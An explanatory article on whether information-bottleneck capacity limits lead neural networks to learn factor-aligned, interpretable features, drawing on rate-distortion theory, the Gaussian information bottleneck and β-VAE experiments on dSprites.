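# Information-bottleneck capacity limits as a way to learn factor-aligned, inspectable features

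## The claim and the terms it uses

Information-bottleneck methods train a neural network while limiting how much information one part of it can pass to another. Some researchers hope that, besides compressing information, this limit makes the network's internal features (quantities that respond to some property of the input) match the things that vary in the data. A person could then look at a feature and know what it stands for.

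The usual test case is *dSprites*, by Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), a set of 737,280 images, each 64 by 64 pixels and showing one white shape on a black background. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart, and it comes in 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination occurs exactly once. Shape, size, orientation and position are the generative factors, meaning the variables that produced the image. Matthey and colleagues built the set as a "unit test", a small check with known right answers, for methods that try to recover such factors from images alone.

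Suppose an encoder receives one of these images and can pass on only a few nats about it (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). A decoder then has to redraw the image from that information. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, tested a simplified version of this setup. They gave the model the true factors instead of using an image encoder, and let training determine how much noise to add to each factor, under a total information limit that they raised from 0.5 to 25 nats. At 3.1 nats the redrawn images were blurs in the right place. Size came through at 7.3 nats, shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8. Their explanation is that information about position improves the redrawn image most, because a shape that is off by even a few pixels matches the original much less closely.

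The result is attractive because a person would describe the images in much the same terms. But the model received the factors as separate inputs, so the experiment is evidence about which factors the model encodes when capacity is tight. It doesn't test whether an encoder that starts from pixels would find those factors or keep them separate.

### Codes, rates and nats

An encoder is a function, here a neural network, that turns an input into a list of numbers called a code. Each number is a latent coordinate. A decoder uses the code to reconstruct the input or to predict something about it. The decoder's error is the distortion, and the amount of information the code carries about the input is the rate.

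The exact measure of rate is mutual information, written I(x; z) for an input x and a code z. It is the average drop in uncertainty about x that comes from seeing z. It ranges from zero, when x and z are independent, to the whole uncertainty about x, when z identifies x exactly. For dSprites, with every image equally likely, that uncertainty is the natural logarithm of 737,280, or about 13.5 nats. Position accounts for 6.9 of them, orientation for 3.7, size for 1.8 and shape for 1.1. (A fair coin flip carries 0.69 nats.) At the smallest budgets, the model of Burgess and colleagues split its nats evenly between horizontal and vertical position. With 3.1 nats in total, each axis gets about 1.55, which is enough to distinguish only roughly five of its 32 positions and explains the blurs.

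Mutual information is hard to compute for a neural network, so researchers usually limit a stand-in for it, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are the same. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder produces a bell curve for each latent coordinate, and the decoder receives a random draw from that curve. Training penalizes the KL divergence between each curve and a fixed reference curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the encoder produces the reference curve for every image, the penalty is zero, but the decoder receives no information about the image. To make images distinguishable, the encoder has to move the means apart or narrow the curves, and both increase the divergence, which is measured in nats. The β-VAE in the title of Burgess and colleagues' paper multiplies this penalty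 by a factor β, usually above 1.

The charge is a ceiling on the rate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, write out the relation:

average KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's Gaussian distribution over codes for one input, q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole data set, and p(z) is the reference distribution. The last term is never negative, so the average KL divergence of q(z|x) from p(z) is at least as large as the true rate. It can be much larger. Rotation appeared at 23.8 nats, for example, but a code can carry at most 13.5 nats about which dSprites image it came from. Figures like these are best read as upper limits on the true rate.

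A rate means little without the random draw, because a single exact real number has unlimited digits and could in principle hold any amount of information. Murphy (2026) likewise points out in *From independent patches to coordinated attention* that the internal values of standard networks are exact points, so one has to introduce randomness before measuring or restricting the information in them.

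### Three limits that share the name "capacity"

An *information limit* is a cap or a penalty on the rate of a noisy code. Burgess and colleagues call this capacity and measure it in nats.

A *width limit* caps the number of coordinates in a code, or of neurons in a layer. (A neuron is one unit of a network, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input.) A narrow code can still carry a lot of information, though people often assume otherwise. *Autoencoders*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning*, notes that a one-dimensional code could in theory represent every training example, given a powerful enough encoder. A single 32-bit number can take more than four billion values, which is several thousand for every image in dSprites. A code can also leave some of its width unused. Burgess and colleagues gave their β-VAE ten latent coordinates,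 and on a colored version of dSprites two of them carried practically no information. The textbook chapter uses "capacity" in a different sense, to mean how complicated a function the encoder and decoder can compute.

Width matters a great deal in transformers, the network design behind current language models and many vision models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or, for images, square patches. Each token has a residual stream, a long vector that starts as a description of the token and to which every layer adds its results. Attention heads read from the residual stream of one token and write to that of another, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the other main component, work on each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the residual stream as a communication channel and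 compare its number of dimensions to "bandwidth". They expect this bandwidth to be in very high demand, since a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Bandwidth in this sense is width, not information measured in nats. Training a standard transformer does not penalize the number of nats the residual stream carries, and no noise is deliberately added to the stream.

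A *sparsity limit* caps or penalizes the number of features active at once. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, use such a limit. A sparse code can still carry a lot of information. The choice of which 20 out of 10,000 features are active can alone carry about 142 nats, roughly ten times what is needed to identify one dSprites image.

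The claim is about limits on information. Results on narrow layers and sparse dictionaries are relevant to it only to the extent that narrowness and sparsity push a network in the same direction as an information limit, which needs a separate argument.

### Factor-aligned and inspectable

A code is factor-aligned, or "disentangled" in the literature, when each latent coordinate responds to one generative factor and hardly at all to the others. Locatello and colleagues note that disentanglement has no single accepted formal definition, although most of the field shares the intuition that a change in one factor should change one coordinate. A feature is inspectable when a person can state its meaning and use that meaning to predict what the feature does on new inputs. Neither property implies the other, though the two are easy to confuse.

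A coordinate can be perfectly factor-aligned and still be hard to interpret. For example, it might depend only on the size of a shape but put the sizes in a scrambled order, so that the smallest shape gets 0.7, the next −1.2, the next 0.1 and so on. A person who watched it while the shape grew would struggle to say what it tracked. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, show that the usual definition of disentanglement permits this, and they add the condition that the coordinate must, on average, rise steadily or fall steadily with its factor. Even then, the coordinate is interpretable only if people understand the factor. In their example of a ripe apple, the generative factors include the biological processes that made it look ripe, which most people could not name. Everyone understands "redness", but it did not cause the apple's appearance.

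A feature can be inspectable without being factor-aligned. For example, two coordinates might move a shape along the two diagonals of an image. Each mixes horizontal and vertical position, yet anyone can say what each does and predict the next picture. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) reported a similar case in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, where they showed people dSprites codes. One participant worked out that two dials of a VAE moved the object "in the diagonal way", but the paths were also curved, and the participant found them confusing.

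The same study gives a rough idea of how much alignment helps. Participants turned five dials, one per coordinate, to make one image match another. The fifteen crowd workers who did this for dSprites completed 75% of the puzzles with a model whose dials were the true factors, 51% with a VAE and 15% with a plain autoencoder, which has no information limit. In a separate session, a participant named all five dials of the true-factor model on the first question. Alignment therefore seems to help people a lot, at least when someone has chosen simple factors. The method of inspection also matters. When Ross and colleagues showed other workers static pictures and asked whether a dial was set low, medium or high, answers were close to guesswork for the true rotation dial, where a shape turned very slightly looks much like one turned almost a full circle.

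### Why interpretability researchers want this

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. Elhage and colleagues motivate this work by noting that people who create and use large language models keep discovering capabilities, some of them harmful, that they did not know the models had. They also observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no particular reason for any single dimension to mean anything. Researchers therefore have to search for meaningful directions after training, and what they find may partly be a product of the search. Marconato and colleagues treat this as a problem of faithfulness, since nothing guarantees that concepts extracted from a trained network carry the same information as the network's own representation.

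Limiting information during training might avoid the need to search for features afterward. If the limit itself led the network to give each factor its own coordinate, the features would be readable by construction. Where the limited code is the only route to the output, explaining its coordinates would account for all the information available to the rest of the network. Researchers can also add a limit after training, but they then study the network under disturbances it never encountered while learning. In a recent example of the first approach, Murphy trains small vision transformers with a noisy channel after every attention head, penalizing the information sent through it, and argues that the resulting models are "intrinsically more interpretable".

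### The argument in five premises

Few authors state the whole argument in one place. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. *A limited encoder keeps what most reduces its error per nat.* Burgess and colleagues argue this for the β-VAE under a very tight budget. As the budget grows, the code describes position more and more precisely until further precision is worth less than a first rough description of size. "Error" here means whatever the training objective measures, which for dSprites is a comparison pixel by pixel.

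2. *In ordinary data, that information consists of the generative factors.* Locatello and colleagues describe the picture of the world behind this. Nature first draws a handful of meaningful variables, such as what an object is and where it stands, and then produces the image from them. In dSprites this is true because the program that drew the images worked that way. For a photograph nobody has the list. Burgess and colleagues already ran into the problem with a set of rendered chairs, where they could not say exactly what the right coordinates would be.

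3. *Each factor gets its own coordinate.* A code could hold all the right information and still smear every factor across every coordinate. Burgess and colleagues offer a hypothesis about why a β-VAE would not. Factors differ in how much precision they repay, and because the noise in each coordinate is independent, the encoder can give each factor its own level of precision only by keeping them in separate coordinates.

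4. *People can inspect such coordinates.* For years researchers in this area took it for granted. When Ross and colleagues ran their study, they knew of no earlier work that had compared the standard scores for disentanglement with what people understand.

5. *All this holds for large models trained on natural data.* The interest for interpretability depends on this premise, because nobody needs help reading a model of white hearts on a black background. It asks for the first four to hold together when the factors are unknown, numerous and correlated, and when the limit sits somewhere inside a network with many layers.

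Only the first premise is about compression itself. The second is about the world that produced the data and the fourth is about human readers, so a better encoder would not make either true.

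## Which information a limited code keeps

Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, gives a precise version of the first premise, that a limited encoder keeps what most reduces its error per nat. Claude Shannon set out the theory in 1959. It takes as given how often each input x occurs and a distortion measure, a number for how bad it is to reconstruct x as x̂. For images and sounds, the usual measure is squared error.

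### The cheapest code for a given error

The rate-distortion function is

R(D) = the smallest I(x; x̂) among all encodings whose average distortion is at most D

The search covers every possible noisy encoder, so no network can reach an average error of D with fewer than R(D) nats. Codes exist that come arbitrarily close to R(D), although *Lossy compression theory*, from the Stanford Data Compression Class, explains that reaching it can require compressing very many inputs together in one block. A neural encoder treats one image at a time, but R(D) is still the lower bound on its rate because that rate is a mutual information, not a count of stored bits.

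For a single Gaussian number with variance σ² (its average squared distance from the mean) and squared error, the function has a simple form:

R(D) = ½ ln(σ²/D) if D is below σ², and 0 otherwise

The zero is there because always guessing the mean requires no information and gives an error of σ². *Differential entropy*, a set of lecture slides from Linköping University, proves the rest of the formula. The information in x̂ is the initial uncertainty about x minus the uncertainty that remains once x̂ is known. The remaining uncertainty is about the error x − x̂, whose mean square is at most D. A Gaussian has the most uncertainty of any distribution with a given variance, so the remaining uncertainty is at most ½ ln(2πeD). Subtracting that from the initial ½ ln(2πeσ²) gives the formula as a lower bound, which a code with independent Gaussian error attains.

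Solving the formula for the squared error gives D = σ²e^(−2R). Each extra bit (0.69 nats) cuts the error to a quarter. A small increase in the rate R lowers the error by 2D per nat, so it helps much more when the remaining error is large.

### Components enter one at a time

With several independent components, the best policy follows from that rate of return. Spend on the component with the largest remaining error until its error has fallen to the level of the next largest, then spend on both, and so on. Information theorists call this reverse water-filling. For a water level θ, component i gets

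rate of component i = max(0, ½ ln(variance of i / θ))

Components whose variance exceeds θ each have error θ. The others get no rate, so their error equals their variance.

Suppose three independent numbers describe a spoken word: its loudness, pitch and duration, with variances 16, 4 and 1 in some units.

| Water level θ | Loudness (nats) | Pitch (nats) | Duration (nats) | Total rate (nats) | Total squared error |
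|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 9 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 | 2.08 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 2.08 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 4.16 | 0.75 |

The best code uses the first 0.69 nats of capacity entirely for loudness. It then divides additional capacity equally between loudness and pitch until the total reaches 2.08 nats, when it starts to encode duration too. It leaves out each component completely below that component's threshold, because including it faintly would increase the total error. For example, spreading the first 0.69 nats evenly over all three components gives a total error of 13.2, compared with 9 when all of it goes to loudness.

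Training usually minimizes error + β × rate rather than capping the rate, which gives the same family of codes. Adding rate to a component reduces its error, D, by 2D per nat at the margin. This lowers the total as long as 2D is above β, so the water level settles at β/2. At β = 8 the code keeps only loudness, and duration appears once β drops below 2.

The order depends on the units, because squared error gives more weight to components with larger numerical variance. Recording duration in units a tenth the size raises its variance from 1 to 100 and makes it the first component to enter, even though the words sound the same.

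Correlation between factors can keep the optimal code from aligning with them. If loud words also tend to be high-pitched, the code allocates capacity to the uncorrelated directions of the data, which are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, starting with the highest variance. The first nats would then go to a blend of loudness and pitch, even if a person would name those two as the factors. TU Berlin's *Gaussian Rate-Distortion and Reverse Waterfilling* describes this method of decorrelating the data and then allocating capacity as the foundation of transform coding.

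Images are not Gaussian. For a single component with a different distribution, the Gaussian formula gives only an upper limit on R(D), and the exact function can be hard to calculate. The thresholds above are therefore better read as an example of what a capacity limit does than as a prediction for any particular data set.

### A target in place of reconstruction error

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) objected in *The information bottleneck method* that rate-distortion theory requires a distortion measure to be chosen first, and that an arbitrary choice amounts to "an arbitrary feature selection". Their main example was speech. Nobody knows the correct error measure for sound, because what matters in it depends on the listener's auditory system and early experience. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the waveform, so a code for the words alone could be far smaller, but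 squared error on the waveform does not reveal this.

Their remedy was to name a second variable y, the target, and let it define relevance. For speech it might be the transcript or the speaker's identity. The encoder sees only x and produces a code z that minimizes

I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

The first term is the rate. The second rewards information about the target. At β = 0 every input gets the same code, and as β grows the code becomes more detailed. (This β multiplies the information to keep, so a large value means little compression. In a β-VAE it multiplies the rate, and a large value means a lot.)

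For any fixed β, Tishby and colleagues derived the form of the best encoder:

q(z|x) is proportional to q(z) · exp(−β KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)))

The KL divergence compares two predictions about the target, one made from the full input and one made from the code. It acts as the distortion measure, but it follows from the derivation instead of being chosen in advance. Two recordings that support the same predictions about the transcript can share a code without losing information about the transcript, however different they sound. The formula has to be solved iteratively, because p(y|z) on the right-hand side depends on the encoder that the formula defines.

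The use of mutual information to measure relevance was at first based on intuition. According to *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), later work connected the method to ordinary lossy compression under logarithmic loss. The decoder outputs a probability for each possible y, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. The bottleneck is thus still a rate-distortion problem, and someone still has to decide what counts as an error by choosing y.

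The effect of compression depends on whether the target is separate from the input. Bozkurt, Esmaeili and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rate-Regularization and Generalization in VAEs* that a code for a label can drop information irrelevant to the label, whereas a VAE's target is the input itself, so any compression must raise the distortion. All of the input's information is relevant to a VAE, but some of it reduces distortion less per nat than the rest.

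### The Gaussian bottleneck, with one input and two targets

In *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005) solved the problem exactly for jointly Gaussian inputs and targets. The best code is a noisy linear projection of the input x onto eigenvectors of the matrix Σx|y Σx⁻¹, where Σx is the covariance of the input and Σx|y is its covariance once the target is known. Each eigenvalue λ lies between 0 and 1 and gives the share of variance in one direction that the target leaves unexplained. It is 0 when the target fully determines that direction and 1 when the two are unrelated.

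Each direction switches on at its own critical value,

β = 1/(1 − λ)

and beyond it receives ½ ln((β − 1)(1 − λ)/λ) nats. In one of their examples the best direction has λ = 0.95, so the code stays empty until β reaches 20. At the threshold a new direction starts with zero weight and grows from there. The number of components jumps while the information changes smoothly.

The three measurements of a spoken word show how much the target matters. Take two targets, each a pair of noisy readings:

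- Target A contains a good reading of loudness, which leaves 10% of its variance unexplained, and a poor reading of duration, which leaves 80%.
- Target B has them the other way round, with a good reading of duration and a poor one of loudness.

Neither target contains anything about pitch. At β = 3 the best code for each target uses 1.45 nats, all on loudness for target A and all on duration for target B. Duration was the last component to enter when the aim was reconstruction. At β = 5 each code also includes its target's weaker component. Pitch doesn't enter either code at any β, although its variance is four times that of duration. Variance no longer affects the ranking because λ is a ratio and doesn't depend on units.

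Using the wrong criterion can lose most of the information about the target. At the same 1.45 nats, the reconstruction code from the table would use 1.07 for loudness and 0.38 for pitch. It would carry about 0.1 nats about target B, compared with 0.95 for the code made for target B.

*Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde, 2025) explains why the second component enters the code later than the first. Each component can supply only a limited amount of relevant information, however precisely the code records it. The second enters when the amount the first could still supply has fallen to the most the second could ever supply. For target A, a perfect record of loudness would give 1.15 nats about the target, and a perfect record of duration would give 0.11. Duration should therefore enter when loudness has supplied 1.04 nats, and it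 does, at β = 5. From there the two share extra rate equally, as in water-filling. If two components are equally informative, they enter together.

If the target is a single noisy reading of loudness plus pitch, the best code has one coordinate, which tracks their sum. A loud, low-pitched word and a quiet, high-pitched one can therefore get the same code. Loudness and pitch are separate, independent factors in these data, but the optimal bottleneck merges them because predicting the target requires only their sum.

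Such jumps also occur outside the Gaussian case. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) cites earlier observations of them in general bottleneck problems and in the latent codes of β-VAEs as β varies.

### Making the rate trainable

Exact methods cover discrete and jointly Gaussian variables, but photographs fit neither case well. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) replaced both mutual information terms with quantities a neural network can compute.

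Measuring I(z; y) requires the true probability of each target given the code, which is out of reach. So they train a decoder, d(y|z), to predict the target. On average no decoder can predict better than the true probabilities do, which gives a lower bound:

I(z; y) ≥ H(y) + average of ln d(y|z)

H(y) is the uncertainty of the target. The data fix it, so training can ignore it. For the rate they use the KL penalty of a VAE, with its fixed reference p(z), as a ceiling on I(x; z). Putting the two together gives a loss to minimize:

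average of [ −ln d(y|z) + β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) ]

Apart from the constant H(y), this is an upper bound on the true loss. A poor decoder makes the code look less informative than it is, and a poorly matched reference makes it appear to use more capacity than it does, but neither error can make the code look better.

The code z is sampled at random, and gradient descent can't adjust the encoder through a random sample. The encoder therefore usually outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and z is set to the mean plus the standard deviation times noise drawn separately from a standard normal distribution. Small changes in the encoder then change z smoothly. If the target is the input itself, the loss is the β-VAE loss, which at β = 1 is the ordinary VAE loss.

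Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Their best network misclassified 1.13% of test images, against 1.38% for the same kind of network without the bottleneck. Performance was best at a measured rate of roughly 10 to 100 bits, though naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits. Part of the surplus may be slack in the bound, and part may be real information about the image that is unrelated to the digit. The measured rate doesn't separate the two, so a code that does well on this loss is not necessarily minimal. When they raised β above about 0.01, the information fell below 3.3 bits and the error rate rose sharply.

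### Equal bounds, very different rates

An ordinary VAE trains on the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, a lower limit on the log probability that the model assigns to the data. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, write it as −(D + R), where R is the average KL divergence and D is the average of minus the log probability that the decoder gives to the correct input. With H for the uncertainty of the data, they show that

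H − D ≤ I(x; z) ≤ R

D + R therefore can't be lower than H. But with flexible enough networks, many different models reach D + R = H, so the ELBO can't be used to choose among them.

The dSprites images have 13.5 nats of uncertainty. One model identifies each image exactly, with a rate of 13.5 and a distortion of 0. Another encodes nothing, and its decoder draws one of the images at random, for a rate of 0 and a distortion of 13.5. A third encodes only position, at a rate of 6.9, and its decoder picks at random among the 720 images with a shape in that place, for a distortion of 6.6. A fourth encodes shape, size and orientation but not position, for a rate of 6.6 and a distortion of 6.9. All four have the same ELBO, so the ELBO doesn't determine how much information the code carries or which information it carries.

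Alemi and colleagues demonstrated the problem about quantity with a toy data set. A hidden variable took one of two values, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and noise blurred the observation so that it carried 0.5 nats about the hidden value. They trained the same flexible model in two ways, and both versions learned to reproduce the data distribution almost perfectly. The version trained on the ELBO had a rate of 0.0002 nats, so it ignored its code. The version penalized for any departure from a rate of 0.5 nats reached 0.4999, and its codes formed two clusters with about 70% and 30% of the data. Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same results.

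The success depended on knowing the right rate in advance, and nobody knows that rate for photographs. Changing β would not have helped. Bozkurt and colleagues note that for unlimited networks the objective reduces to (1 − β) I(x; z) minus a constant, so the code carries no information when β is above 1 and as much as possible when β is below 1. Burgess and colleagues avoid this problem with β by setting a target for the rate directly.

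Limiting how much information a code can hold does not determine which information it keeps. Fertig, Arbabi and Alemi (2018), in *β-VAEs can retain label information even at high compression*, observe that the objective alone does not distinguish salient from trivial information. In their analysis, which information is kept depends on the decoder. A simple decoder predicts each pixel separately given the code, so its distortion is a sum over pixels. A piece of information lowers that sum once for each pixel it helps predict, so the code favors information that affects many pixels. A more powerful decoder, which predicts each pixel partly from the pixels before it, can infer much of the shared structure without the code.

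The experiments fit this account. On MNIST, codes trained with simpler decoders kept more information about the digit shown. From around 17 nats upward, they generally kept much of it, although training never used the labels. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, most codes showed no preference for information about the alphabet. So the ranking in the first premise comes partly from using a weak decoder, and a better decoder could weaken it.

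### Information without coordinates

Even when the distortion and decoder are fixed, the theory ranks information but not the coordinates used to encode it. R(D) is a single number for each level of error, and a code that sends loudness and pitch separately can have the same rate and error as one that sends two rotated mixtures of them. The Gaussian bottleneck doesn't determine the coordinates either. Its standard solution uses eigenvectors, but Galstyan and colleagues show that components that overlap in direction and correlate with one another can also be optimal.

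## The order in which a β-VAE encodes factors as capacity grows

The model that Burgess and colleagues trained on dSprites encoded factors one after another as its capacity grew, much as rate-distortion theory predicts for independent components. Their work built on the β-VAE, a small change to the variational autoencoder that Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*.

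### How a variational autoencoder works

Kingma and Welling assume that a random process first draws hidden numbers z from the reference distribution p(z) and then draws the observation x from a distribution p(x|z) that depends on them. The model has to learn how z produces x and which values of z could have produced a particular x.

A β-VAE trains an encoder and a decoder together. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent coordinate, and the code is z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. For dSprites, the decoder takes z and outputs the probability that each pixel is white. Gradient descent adjusts both networks to raise the log probability of the actual image and to lower the KL divergence of the code's distribution from the reference distribution.

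One random draw per image was enough for Kingma and Welling when each step averaged over about 100 images. In symbols, training maximizes

average of ln p(x|z) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

This is the evidence lower bound. It falls short of the log probability ln p(x) by exactly KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the one the decoder implies by Bayes' rule. Raising the bound therefore improves the model of the data, moves the encoder's distribution closer to that one, or does both.

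### What one coordinate costs

When the reference is a standard normal distribution, the KL divergence for one coordinate has an exact formula:

cost = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats

Burgess and colleagues treat the latent coordinates as independent noisy channels, where μ is the signal and σε is the noise. A channel whose mean is 0 and variance is 1 for every input incurs no KL penalty and transmits no information.

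Reducing a coordinate's noise σ increases its KL divergence from the prior. With σ = 0.1, the divergence is 1.8 nats for an image whose mean is 0 and 3.8 nats for one whose mean is 2. If the means vary across the data with variance 1 − σ², the average divergence is −ln σ, or 0.69 nats (one bit) at σ = 0.5 and 2.3 nats at σ = 0.1. If the means are also Gaussian, this average equals the information the coordinate carries.

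In other cases the KL term can exceed the information a coordinate carries about the image. For example, a coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 0.5 for every image has a KL term of 0.32 nats but carries no information.

### A higher price for information

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, began with a constraint: reconstruct the images as well as possible while keeping the KL divergence below some limit. Replacing the limit with a price gives

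average of ln p(x|z) − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Higgins and colleagues expected a higher β to restrict capacity and push the coordinates toward independence, because the coordinates are independent in the reference distribution.

"β-VAE: Learning Basic Visual Concepts with a Constrained Variational Framework" tested the β-VAE on the images now known as dSprites, using its own score. Pairs of images share one factor, such as size, and differ at random in the rest. A simple linear classifier predicts the shared factor using only the average difference between the two codes in each coordinate. Its accuracy was 99.23% with β = 4, against 61.58% for an ordinary VAE.

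However, a model can score well without its coordinates lining up with the factors. Principal component analysis, a standard linear method, reached 84.9%, although Higgins and colleagues say its components do not generally line up with factors. The β = 4 model also fell short of one coordinate per factor. Higgins and colleagues list two coordinates for position, one for size, two for rotation and none for shape. The rotation coordinates looked like a sine and a cosine, and they tracked how the picture looked rather than the angle used to draw it, repeating every quarter turn for a square, every half turn for an ellipse and every full turn for a heart. Higgins and colleagues wrote that alignment with factors people find intuitive was "not guaranteed", although they found it to be very common.

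Alignment peaked at an intermediate β. When β was too low, the code had enough capacity to spread each factor across several coordinates, which mixed the factors together. When β was too high, the code had too little capacity for all the factors, so it blended them or dropped the ones that change few pixels.

Later work supports the idea that alignment peaks at some value of β. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (Sikka, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proved that raising β can never increase the KL divergence or the quality of reconstruction at the optimum. In an exactly solvable linear model, it found that recovery of the true factors was best at a finite β. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (Vu, Wan and Wei, 2026) reports that common alignment scores typically peak at an intermediate β and then collapse, because the coordinates stop carrying information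 about the factors. *L-VAE* (2025) records cases in which a β below 1 improved alignment, so the peak need not lie above 1.

The best value of β also differs between data sets. Higgins and colleagues used 4 for the shapes, 5 for chairs, 20 for rendered faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. They chose β either by using some labels or by looking at the pictures.

### Overlapping codes keep similar images together

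Burgess and colleagues proposed an explanation for why penalizing capacity should produce coordinates that people recognize, starting with the decoder's mistakes. When capacity is low, the encoder maps images to wide bell curves whose means lie close together, so the curves for different images overlap. A value from the overlap between two images could have come from either one, so the decoder will sometimes reconstruct the wrong image.

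Such a mistake adds little reconstruction error if the two images look alike, as with two hearts one pixel apart, but much more if the hearts are in opposite corners. When codes overlap, the model can therefore keep the error lowest by giving similar images neighboring codes, so that a small step along a coordinate makes a small change in the image.

Burgess and colleagues trained two models on pictures of a single blurred spot on a black background, varying only the spot's horizontal and vertical position. With β = 1, the model spread these two factors over four coordinates. Small steps in these coordinates usually moved the spot by a small, consistent amount, but at some boundaries it jumped. Reconstructions near those boundaries were often poor, and some showed two spots. With β = 150, the model used two coordinates and the spot moved smoothly.

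The experiment shows that a tight budget can produce a more compact and orderly code. It doesn't explain why a coordinate should follow one factor instead of a mixture, because rotating the coordinates would keep neighboring points just as close together. To explain that, Burgess and colleagues use a separate argument about the independent noise in each coordinate.

### Setting the number of nats directly

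The rest of their explanation concerns order: scarce nats should go first to the factor that improves the reconstruction most. Testing this requires control over the number of nats, which β gives only indirectly. Burgess and colleagues therefore used a different objective:

average of ln p(x|z) − γ |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|

C is the target capacity in nats, and γ sets the penalty when the KL divergence deviates from C. A γ of 1,000 was large enough to keep the divergence close to C throughout training.

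β fixes the price of a nat and lets the data determine how many the code buys, whereas C fixes the quantity. In simple cases the two lead to the same place. Take the spoken word from the previous section, with variances of 16 for loudness, 4 for pitch and 1 for duration, and suppose that the decoder assumes Gaussian errors with a variance of 1. A price of β = 4 and a target of C = 0.69 nats then have the same optimal code, which describes only loudness. Lowering β or raising C brings in pitch next.

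Because of the absolute value, the objective penalizes a KL divergence below C as well as one above it. With γ at 1,000, falling one nat short adds as much to the loss as 1,000 nats of reconstruction error, so the model will reach C even when it has nothing useful left to encode.

### The order on dSprites, with the factors supplied

Burgess and colleagues used this objective in their dSprites experiment with the true factors as inputs. The model multiplied each factor by a learned scale and added noise of a learned size before passing it to the decoder. C rose steadily from 0.5 to 25 nats over a single training run.

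| Total capacity | What the model encoded or redrew |
|---|---|
| Below 5 nats | Position only, with equal shares for the two directions |
| About 6 nats | Size begins to receive capacity |
| 7.3 nats | Redrawn shapes have the right size |
| 15.4 nats | Redrawn shapes are also of the right kind |
| 23.8 nats | Rotation is also right, and the images look almost identical to the originals |

The model began encoding size before it had fully encoded position. At a capacity of 6 nats, split evenly, the horizontal and vertical axes had at most 3 nats each, enough to distinguish about 20 of the 32 positions on each axis. This fits with diminishing returns from encoding position more precisely. The order also doesn't follow the number of values each factor has, since the model encoded shape, which has only 3 values, before orientation, which has 40.

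The order is more trustworthy than the figures in nats, which are only upper limits on the true rate. Alignment was also built into the design. Each factor had its own scale and noise, so the model could not mix factors before they reached the decoder. The result shows an order of encoding for one data set and one pixel-by-pixel error, but it is not evidence that an encoder can discover the factors.

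### The same schedule starting from pixels

Burgess and colleagues then restored the image encoder and applied the schedule to a full β-VAE. For dSprites, they raised C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. They judged the codes by eye, using latent traversals. For each traversal, they encoded one image, varied a single coordinate from −3 to 3 with the others fixed, and decoded each resulting code into an image.

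On the colored version of dSprites, five active coordinates each changed one factor (vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape or rotation), and three more changed color. The reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals, whereas a β-VAE with a fixed high β tends to produce blurry ones. The schedule's main practical appeal was that a tight capacity limit early in training helped separate the factors, and a looser one later let the model add detail.

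The other test used 3D Chairs, a set of images rendered from 1,394 chair models. Traversals changed viewing angle, size, and the style of the legs and back, and the images in between looked like plausible chairs. But Burgess and colleagues were unsure what the right coordinates were, and wrote that each traversal seemed to change "one or few" features. Looking at traversals cannot show whether a coordinate that changes two features together is a failure or reflects a real regularity in how people design chairs.

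Later controlled tests, including the large comparison by Locatello and colleagues, qualified these early results. The schedule is still in use. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026), for example, includes a target C that starts at zero and rises during training.

### Later measurements of the order

Other groups have since seen factors enter in sequence when the encoder receives only pixels. Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2018), in *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces*, trained a model on scenes with two balls of different sizes, raising C from 0 to 12 nats. They explain that the model tends to encode the larger ball's position first, then the smaller ball's when capacity allows. In most cases the model encoded the two balls in separate coordinates, while no coordinate in an ordinary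 VAE represented a single factor. The comparison is useful because both factors are positions, and the larger ball affects more pixels.

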